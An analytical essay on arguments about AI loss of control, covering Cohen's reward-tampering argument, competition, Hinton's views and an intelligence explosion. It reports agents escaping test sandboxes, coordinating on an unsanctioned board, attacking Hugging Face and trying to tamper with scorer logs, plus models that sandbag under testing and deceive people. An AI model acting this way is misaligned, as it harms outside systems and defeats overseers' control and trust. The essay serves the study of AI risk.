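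The animal neglects its own survival, so it is a poor model of a dangerous AI. An AI that did the same would be useless but fairly safe. It would become dangerous only if it planned far enough ahead to protect its supply of reward.

Bengio's other analogy, the corporation, includes this kind of planning. Society wants companies to supply useful things without doing harm, but it tells them only to make as much profit as possible within the law. A company that saves $3 million by polluting may therefore accept a $1 million fine. It may also lobby for laws that suit it, which Bengio compared to wireheading because the company is influencing its own objective.

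The analogy with corporations also suggests a remedy, since governments have passed antitrust and environmental laws. These laws work as long as companies can't control the people who write them. Bengio asked readers to imagine AI systems smarter than the largest corporations and able to act without human staff. That would make the analogy more frightening, but it doesn't show that such a system would want to take control of its reward.

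### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made a more precise argument with Hutter and Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They considered an agent that has to learn its goal from the signals people send it, and concluded that it can never tell whether the goal is the signal itself or what the signal represents.

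In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Because the box is always right, the example removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want.

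Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Normally these are the same, but if somebody holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the agent receives 1 whatever the box shows.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
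2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start out almost certain that the box is what counts.
4. A cheap test is available.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward, unless there is a theoretical reason why it can't.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

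An example shows how the assumptions about testing work. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a day by improving the world and thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera is what counts. Holding up the sheet of paper takes a day. If the box is what counts, the agent loses 0.6. If the camera is what counts, it earns 1 a day instead of 0.6 from then on. Over T days, its expected gain from the test is

0.01 × 0.4 × T − 0.99 × 0.6

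Running the test has negative net value for an agent that plans less than about 149 days ahead. An agent that plans only a month ahead will therefore leave the camera alone, while one that plans ten years ahead will run the test. The test will always favour the camera, because the computer passes on the camera's number.

People would notice the sheet of paper and switch the agent off. To keep its reward for a long time, the agent would have to stop them, and Cohen argued that it would then keep reducing the remaining risks, even the risk of a comet. He reasoned that an agent that can raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so, because nothing in its objective penalizes effort. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing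 food.

The last part of this reasoning is weaker than the rest. The improvement in Cohen's example is worth less than a millionth of the total reward, so a tiny penalty for using resources would stop the agent from pursuing it. The agent would still prevent its own shutdown, because that is worth nearly all of the reward.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Cohen accepted that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, the explanation "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than one that involves the planet Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. Assumption 3 therefore fails, and the program never tests anything. He thought the argument would still apply to an agent that needs a detailed model of the real world, because it would already know about cameras and computers.

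Cohen's interviewers suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent to ignore them. He replied that people would need some signal to mark the numbers as false, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He was still interested in whether designers could make the camera explanation so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

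*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes another defence, current-RF optimization, in which the agent judges the future by its present reward function. Suppose a factory robot gets one point for each part it assembles and could rewrite its program to award itself a million points for nothing. Its present reward function gives zero points to a future with no parts, so it has no reason to rewrite its program. Hutter also co-wrote the 2022 paper, and the two results are compatible. The defence works if designers can write down a reward for the right thing, whereas the agent with the box has to work out the right thing from a signal.

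Alex Turner made a more basic objection in the essay on reward mentioned earlier, arguing that training shapes an agent's behaviour without making reward the thing it values. He later added that the essay is about methods that adjust a network directly, without using a model to plan. Cohen's agent learns a model of how its actions lead to reward and picks the actions with the highest predicted total reward, so Turner's objection doesn't apply to it directly.

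It is unclear which kind of agent companies are building. Cohen argues that the most capable ones will have to pursue reward deliberately. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points. The argument is persuasive for games, but a person can learn what scores points in a new game without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard. His argument also requires that an agent that works out what earns reward will be willing to get it by any available means.

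Designers could also keep an agent close to what a trusted person would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, found that a system predicting the person's behaviour has to allow for many possibilities in unfamiliar situations, and that a capable agent can exploit this. They propose a stricter theoretical rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

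### A ban on long-term planners

In April 2024 Cohen, Bengio and Russell joined two legal scholars, Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, in turning the argument into a policy proposal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) extended it from reinforcement learning to any agent that plans over a long period, since such an agent also has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The paper proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

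They chose a ban because they thought testing was unlikely to reveal the danger. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a capable agent may behave well only because it is being tested, and giving it a real opportunity to take control would be reckless. But if regulators can't treat good test results as evidence of safety, they need another way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". Controlling computing resources is a rough way to do this, but it could also block agents that would have been safe.

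### Competition without a plot

Competition can produce dangerous AI systems even if nobody intends to build them. Bengio compared the process to evolution. Many researchers, companies and hackers make small changes to AI systems, the most effective versions survive, and others copy them. If systems with more autonomy do better, each round of copying will favour autonomy. A company or army may also give a system more freedom to try to make it stronger.

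Competition can also remove the people who supervise AI. Suppose two firms use AI to make decisions, and each has to choose whether to pay people to check them. One firm's profit might be:

| | Other firm checks | Other firm stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 80 | 50 |
| This firm stops checking | 110 | 60 |

Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop checking and earn 60 each, although they could have earned 80 each by checking. This happens without any machine deceiving anyone. A government could prevent this outcome with a fine of 35 for failing to check. A firm that didn't check would then earn 75 if its competitor checked and 25 if its competitor didn't check either, compared with 80 and 50 for checking. Rival countries have no government above them to impose such a fine, but Bengio hoped that a shared danger would lead them to a treaty,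 as the fear of nuclear war once did.

The example assumes that mistakes cost the firm less than checking, which isn't always true. An airline whose planes crash loses its passengers. For careless delegation to lead to permanent loss of control, people have to become so dependent on the systems that taking back control is impractical, for example because nobody left at the power company knows how to run the grid. The systems also have to do something harmful. Competition therefore makes the other routes more dangerous, but it would do much less damage if the systems' goals were sound.

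### How the 2024 *Science* paper joins the routes

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, combines these routes in one argument. It has 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that acts on its own. GPT-4 was not autonomous, but people soon adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments.
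2. Such a system may acquire an undesirable goal in any of three ways. A malicious person may give it one, its reward may not capture what its designers wanted, or it may meet situations that its training data didn't cover.
3. People may be unable to stop it, since even simple computer worms have long evaded control and AI is getting better at hacking, manipulation and planning.
4. Competition puts such systems into important roles and discourages people from paying for human checks.
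5. People may then lose control irreversibly.

Any one of the three causes in step 2 is enough to give a system a bad goal. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 27%, and eliminating malicious people would lower it only to 19%. People who disagree about which cause matters most could therefore all sign the paper. The argument still needs step 3, where the evidence was thinnest in 2024. Bengio and colleagues said that systems taking over reward channels or exploiting weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms had been shown only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

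"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asked large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do. This is more permissive than the proposal Bengio, Russell and Hadfield had signed a month earlier, because a developer could build a long-term planning agent if it could show that the agent was safe.

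### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. AI agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

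Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

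Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only those seven days, although agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. According to the noze summary, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' records are not fully reliable evidence of what they did.

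In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. Investigators later gave a different account of the motive. Greenblatt reported that the agents found a way to cheat on every problem within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI explained that some agents had read a published description of ExploitGym, which said that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's own version had no such check. Most of the agents already had the right answer, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

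The agents were therefore trying to influence the process that judged them, which is much closer to reward tampering than an ordinary shortcut is. Their behavior also fits Cohen's first assumption, because they formed detailed hypotheses about how the scoring worked. But they acted on one of those hypotheses for days without finding out it was wrong, whereas Cohen's agent is dangerous because it tests its beliefs about reward and gets them right. They were also trying to pass a particular test, while his agent would try to secure its reward indefinitely.

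The case doesn't settle the dispute with Turner either. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The agents may have been pursuing a high score as a goal, or repeating habits that had earned one before. OpenAI also attributed the agents' persistence to problems they couldn't solve. Its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among those 198.

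Parts of the *Science* paper's argument fit the case better. The reward had encouraged behaviour nobody wanted, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began when agents carried over habits from training in which they were allowed to work together. Human checks failed too. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance. The evidence that competition was to blame is weaker, because OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. It also delayed its largest training runs afterwards, which is some evidence that a leading company will slow down, at least after an accident.

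*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious. According to OpenAI, another recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but then a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered access that might be useful to the group, which is the clearest sign in the case that agents pursued subgoals beyond their task.

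No person ordered the attack, which happened because the model misunderstood a test, so it is not an example of Bengio's malicious builder. It is still relevant to his assumption about access, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Someone could then deliberately use such a model to attack a company.

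## Hinton's comparison of digital and biological intelligence

Geoffrey Hinton's main argument concerns a way of pooling knowledge that copies of a program can use during training and people can't. It is far faster than posting messages, which is how the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated, much as people would. Russell and Cohen ask what a machine more capable than people would do, while Hinton gives a reason to expect such machines. Bengio relies on the same advantage in pooling knowledge for the second hypothesis of his 2023 argument, but Hinton derives it from the difference between computer chips and brains.

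### Mortal and immortal computation

A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. Its transistors hold 0s and 1s, so two chips that run the same program on the same input produce the same result. A trained neural network is a program whose weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, contain what it has learned. Anyone who has saved the weights can run the network again on new machines, even if every machine that ran it before has been destroyed. Hinton calls such a network immortal. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture in Hobart, he joked that this solved the problem of resurrection.

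Keeping software separate from hardware takes a lot of energy. In late 2022 Hinton published a paper on a learning method he called the forward-forward algorithm, and in it he asked what computers could gain by giving up the separation. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying activities by weights and adding up the results, which an analogue circuit can do with very little power. If a voltage represents the activity and a conductance (how easily current passes) represents the weight, the current equals their product, and currents that flow into the same wire add up.

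No two such circuits are exactly alike, though. If the first has a conductance of 3, the second might have 3.3, and it would then produce 0.66. Errors like this across billions of connections would ruin a copied network. Engineers could instead let each circuit learn for itself and adapt to its own irregularities. Its weights would then work only on that circuit, so its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and he thinks brains work this way. One person's connection strengths suit that person's neurons and would be useless in another brain.

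In 2022 Hinton presented mortal computation as a promising way to run enormous networks on a few watts. By May 2023 he gave more weight to its disadvantages. In his Cambridge lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence", he argued that large-scale digital computation was probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge (abstract in Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

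That conclusion assumes that enough energy is available. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* cites Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who argued that computing infrastructure may run into physical limits before it can support superintelligence. Such limits would restrict the number and size of the copies of a network that could run, but they would not remove the copies' advantage over people.

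### Averaging what many copies learn

Suppose two copies of a network both start with a certain weight at 0.50. The first copy reads a text that would raise the weight by 0.04, and the second reads a text that would lower it by 0.02. The copies average the two changes, and both set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight, so each copy learns from both texts although it read only one. The result is the same as if a single network had read both texts before changing its weights.

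Sharing weights works only if the copies are identical, because a given weight has to do the same job in each. In the Hobart lecture, Hinton imagined 10,000 copies reading different parts of the internet. At Queen's University in Canada, he compared them to a thousand students who each take a different course. According to another summary by Stellar Moments, he said that if the students could share weights as they went along, each would end up knowing all thousand courses.

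Brains and other mortal computers have to use a slower method, which Hinton calls distillation. The learner adjusts its own connections until it can reproduce the teacher's outputs. In machine learning, the teacher can speed this up by giving more than the right answer. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories passes on at most about 10 bits when it names one of them, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. If it also reports that the picture is 90% likely to be a van, 9% a lorry and almost certainly not a carrot, the learner finds out something about how similar those categories are. A human teacher can't give a list like that for every thought. In the abstract of his October 2023 University of Toronto lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton called education "a slow and painful process".

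### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. This is reasonable, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, and a long sentence has about 100 letters. In an interview extract on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton has said that digital copies of a network with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. If each weight takes up 8 bits, the total is 8 trillion bits.

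| One exchange between copies | Bits | Equivalent in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's example in Hobart | 1 billion | 10 million |
| His figure for a trillion connections | about 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| A trillion weights of 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 80 billion |

At five seconds a sentence, somebody would need about 12,700 years to listen to 80 billion of them.

But these figures measure the size of the updates, and most of the bits in an update are not new information. If each of the 10,000 copies reads 1,000 sentences between exchanges, at 100 bits a sentence, it takes in at most 100,000 bits. The update it computes from that reading can't carry more information than the reading did, even if storing it takes 8 trillion bits. Engineers who train networks across many machines can often discard most of the bits in each update with little loss.

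Together the copies have read ten million sentences, or a billion bits. After the exchange, each copy has the benefit of 10,000 readings instead of one, so sharing has multiplied what it learned by at most the number of copies, 10,000, which is far less than 80 billion. A sentence can also convey more than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener combines it with what they already know. For example, a driver who hears that the bridge is closed can replan the whole journey.

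The corrected advantage is still very large. If 10,000 people divided the same reading between them and each summed up their 1,000 sentences in ten, everyone would have 100,000 sentences to listen to. At five seconds each, that would take nearly six days without sleep. The copies of the model finish sharing what they learned before they start the next batch of text.

### A better learning rule

Hinton's second reason for thinking that digital systems learn better concerns backpropagation, which he helped introduce and which nearly all large networks use to adjust their weights. It works out how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error. For example, a network with only two weights might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6 when the right answer is 5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times as much, because the second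 weight multiplies it. The same increase in the second weight raises the output by only twice as much. Backpropagation therefore lowers both weights and lowers the first more, for example to 1.94 and 2.96, which gives 5.74.

To correct a weight, backpropagation needs the exact values of weights in later layers. In a mortal computer nobody knows those values, so the corrections would be wrong. The forward-forward algorithm avoids this problem by running the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on made-up data. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the made-up data, without information from the layers above. Hinton reported that on small problems the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well.

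Hinton told the television journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more, according to an extract on Digital Scholarship. He took this to suggest that the chatbots had a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

The chatbot may know more simply because it has read far more, which weakens the comparison. Somebody who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 50,000 times as much text. The brain's connections also have to control muscles and make sense of what the eyes see, as well as store knowledge. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so nobody can yet say that backpropagation is better.

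### Doubts about the comparison

By the same figures, people seem to learn much more from each example. A person who lives to 70 has about 2.2 billion seconds of experience, or one second for every 45,000 connections. Brains may use their many connections to learn a lot from very little data, while language models fit a great deal of data into few connections. Hinton points out that a reader learns roughly what "scrummed" means from the single sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan", and he thinks language models understand sentences in much the same way. But when a model picks up a word like this in a conversation, its weights don't change, so other copies of the model learn nothing from it.

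This limits the argument for present systems, which share weights during training and then mostly stop learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and has co-founded a company to do it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he succeeds, Hinton's argument becomes stronger, since a million copies working in different offices could pool what they learned each day. Until then, a company can train the next version of its model on records of the current version's conversations, which is slower but still something human brains can't do.

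Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. A team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei found in 2018 that the number of training steps roughly follows

steps = m × (1 + c/N)

Here N is the amount of data that all the copies process between exchanges, m is the minimum number of training steps, and c depends on the task. Suppose m is 10,000 and c is the amount that 1,000 copies process between exchanges. Training then takes 20,000 steps with 1,000 copies, 11,000 with 10,000 copies, and 10,100 with 100,000 copies. Using a hundred times as many copies cuts the training time by just under half, because each step has to build on the one before. In Hinton's favour, the team found that c was much larger for harder tasks, so the most ambitious systems can make use of the most copies.

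The last doubt is whether knowing more makes a system more intelligent, since an encyclopaedia contains more facts than any of its readers but isn't more intelligent than they are. Hinton argues that a network can fit so much knowledge into so few connections only by finding what different facts have in common. He asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it replied that both are chain reactions that run at very different speeds and energies. The analogy is good, but we can't tell from a single answer whether the model worked it out or had read something similar.

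Hinton also accepts that imitation has limits. Programs that copied expert Go players could not surpass them, and programs did so only after playing against themselves. He expects language models to move beyond imitation in a similar way, by looking for contradictions among their own beliefs and learning from them. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas a contradiction means only that at least one of two beliefs is wrong.

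Hinton has misjudged this kind of question before, predicting in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. According to CEOInterviews, he has since said he was wrong, partly because he hadn't fully understood what radiologists do.

### From greater intelligence to control

In his 2023 Toronto abstract, Hinton wrote that if digital systems became far more intelligent than people and one of them ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it. He concluded that the most urgent research question was how to make sure that none ever wants to.

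He has two reasons for thinking that it might. One is that control is a useful subgoal for almost any task, and the other is competition. In the same abstract, he said that digital intelligences should be less prone to wars because they did not evolve. Four months later, in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he was less hopeful. Nathan Gardels, editor of *Noema*, reported that Hinton expected competing superintelligences to evolve, with those that grabbed the most resources winning. Both claims could be true, since machines that began without aggressive instincts might acquire them through competition.

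Hinton argues that people couldn't resist because there are few examples of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. His best example is a baby controlling its mother by crying. Answering audience questions in Toronto in October 2023, he guessed that the machines "will take over" and said he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

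Employers manage people cleverer than themselves, and elected politicians direct scientists. Hinton can reply that these gaps in intelligence are small, and that both sides live under the same laws and need each other. The precedent is weak because there are so few cases. Only one species has ever been much more intelligent than all the others, and chimpanzees played no part in designing it. Yann LeCun relies on the fact that people do design AI. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton summed up LeCun's view as the belief that people will be able to make the machines do what they want because they built them.

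Hinton thinks the answer depends on whether the machines will have wants of their own. He told his interviewers in Edinburgh that an intelligent robot would need a built-in sense of self-preservation, if only to avoid damaging itself, and that this would be the start of "a slippery path". He judged it "improbable, but maybe possible" that people could develop superintelligent beings and keep them under control. By contrast, on a panel with Hinton in Las Vegas in August 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called AI a powerful tool that does harm when people use it badly, and objected to "doomerism" (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*). For Li the danger comes from the users, so making the tool more powerful doesn't by itself turn it into a rival.

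### Control by talking

A superintelligence confined to a computer could still talk to the people guarding it. Hinton has warned that AI may one day manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, according to the Greek news report *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (Madata.gr). Researchers can already test part of this claim.

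Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute or at Oxford. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about an unrelated topic.

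| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored above the AI's average by more than chance would explain. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from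 a firm that had raised money for the charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at the debaters' pace, with messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it had written 294-word messages almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted how far people's opinions shifted better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

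This is partly a bandwidth advantage, but not the one Hinton describes. The AI won by communicating more through language, which is a slow channel, and word for word it was about as persuasive as the best people. An adult's persuasive advantage over a three-year-old doesn't come from talking faster. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that current models understand persuasion in ways experts don't. It also can't show what a much more intelligent system could do.

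The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Fading matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it would matter less if an AI were trying to get a password from an engineer, since the engineer would have to be wrong only once. However, an engineer trained to expect such an attempt would be on guard, whereas strangers paid to discuss policy have no reason to be.

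The experiment with the slower AI suggests that people who supervise a powerful system could, as a precaution, limit the length and speed of its messages to them, although nobody has tested whether this would protect them from deception. Egan reported that, according to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's most advanced model had already used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without anybody prompting it to.

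### Maternal instincts

Hinton has concluded that people can't keep control of AI by being cleverer than it. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he rejected the technology companies' hope of keeping AI submissive and proposed building "maternal instincts" into it. Mothers evolved to find their baby's crying unbearable and to get a hormonal reward for looking after the baby, so the more intelligent party serves the less intelligent one.

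Unlike Russell's assistance games and LeCun's built-in objectives, Hinton's proposal gives up human control of AI. Humans would be in the position of a baby, who can get its mother to feed it but can't decide where the family lives or dismiss her. Hinton accepts this because, according to the Hobart summary, he thinks a superintelligent assistant would soon notice that everything works better without its boss, whereas a mother would not want to be rid of her child.

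Hinton also answers the objection that a very capable system could rewrite its own instincts. He argues that most of the AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. He is relying on a system's tendency to keep its goals unchanged, which Bostrom listed among the subgoals that make a badly designed system dangerous. This tendency would preserve mistaken goals as well as good ones. According to BetaKit, one of Hinton's slides said that the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", which is the kind of objective Russell thinks nobody can write down correctly. A machine that was sure it knew what made people happy might overrule them permanently, as parents overrule small children.

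Competition between AIs is a further problem. If Hinton was right at Oxford that the most aggressive systems tend to win, caring AIs would have to be at least as strong as aggressive ones. He thinks only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. Readers pointed out to Bengio the same need for trustworthy defenders, and to meet it, someone would first have to solve the problem of instilling goals.

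Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build the instinct in. When he repeated the comparison at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, researchers still had no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). Hinton nevertheless says he has become slightly more optimistic in the past year or two about designing AI that cares about people, or that only answers questions. He has often put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next 30 years at 10 to 20%. Asked about those figures at a Toronto conference in 2026, he said he "optimistically" believed the risk was below 15%.

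Even developers who thought they had found a method would face the problem behind Bostrom's treacherous turn, which is that good behaviour in a test proves little. In Hobart, Hinton said that AI systems already recognise when they are being tested and pretend to be less capable than they are.

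## The intelligence explosion, from 2009 to 2026

The time available to find a method of the kind Hinton wants depends partly on how fast AI improves. I. J. Good expected improvement to become explosive once machines could design better machines than people can. Mainstream scientists doubted this premise in 2009, and for years afterwards their main arguments did not rely on it. In September 2026 several of them returned to it.

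### The complexity objection

Horvitz and Selman reported that the 2009 panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but that some members wanted more research to define the term. Their report described it as computers designing computers more intelligent than themselves. That description covers a process that takes a week or a century, so panel members may have been doubting different things.

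In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that a runaway intelligence explosion conflicts with what researchers know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity describes how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. They didn't spell out the argument.

Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest route through n addresses. The fastest known method that guarantees finding it takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so each extra address doubles the work. In an hour, a computer that does a trillion steps a second can find the shortest route through 51 addresses, and a computer a million times faster can find it through 71.

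Self-improvement could run into the same problem. Suppose each new design is twice as hard to find as the last, and the first redesign takes a year. If each machine works 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the next redesigns take 16 months and then 21 months, so progress slows. If each machine works three times as fast, they take 8 months and then about 5, and any number of redesigns would fit into three years. The objection therefore holds only if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability to deal with it.

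It also concerns guaranteed answers to the hardest cases. Delivery firms use programs that find nearly the shortest route through thousands of addresses. No computer can search every possible game of Go, but programs beat the best players. Human brains face the same mathematical limits, so they might stop machines only far above human level.

Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". A few such jumps could let a machine escape human control.

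### Russell and Bengio without an explosion

Russell's argument against fixed objectives requires a machine that can overcome human opposition, but it doesn't depend on how quickly the machine became that capable. In *Human Compatible* he takes Good's idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but says that each gain in intelligence might make the next one harder, and the process might peter out. He also points out that an explosion would leave no time to solve the control problem if people hadn't already solved it.

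Russell thinks an intelligence explosion would worsen the danger but isn't its source. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can avoid the harm from an incomplete objective by revising the objective at regular intervals, if the machine changes the world slowly enough. An explosion would make it much harder to avoid harm this way.

Bengio's two hypotheses of 2023 don't mention speed either. He needed a sudden jump only to explain why defenders might lack equally strong AI, and a human researcher could cause that jump by finding one better algorithm. The 2024 *Science* paper that both men signed noted that AI was already helping to automate programming, data collection and chip design, but its argument for loss of control relied on autonomy, bad goals and competition.

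### September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him as writing that this recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he added that it was not yet fully autonomous.

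In 2016 Amodei had led the paper on accidents that set such scenarios aside. He was now basing a policy on one of them, though this did not contradict the paper, which hadn't called them impossible. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

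Later that month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took up the premise in a full research paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Horvitz, who chaired the sceptical panel of 2009 and co-wrote the objection of 2015. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

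Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because developers can deploy a better program almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. In their account, AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further.

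The workforce of automated researchers could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so that capacity could support 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for running models on research.

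Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and think people should take seriously the possibility that it will automate all of it. They cite "tentative extrapolations" suggesting that AI will complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The extrapolations are based on METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

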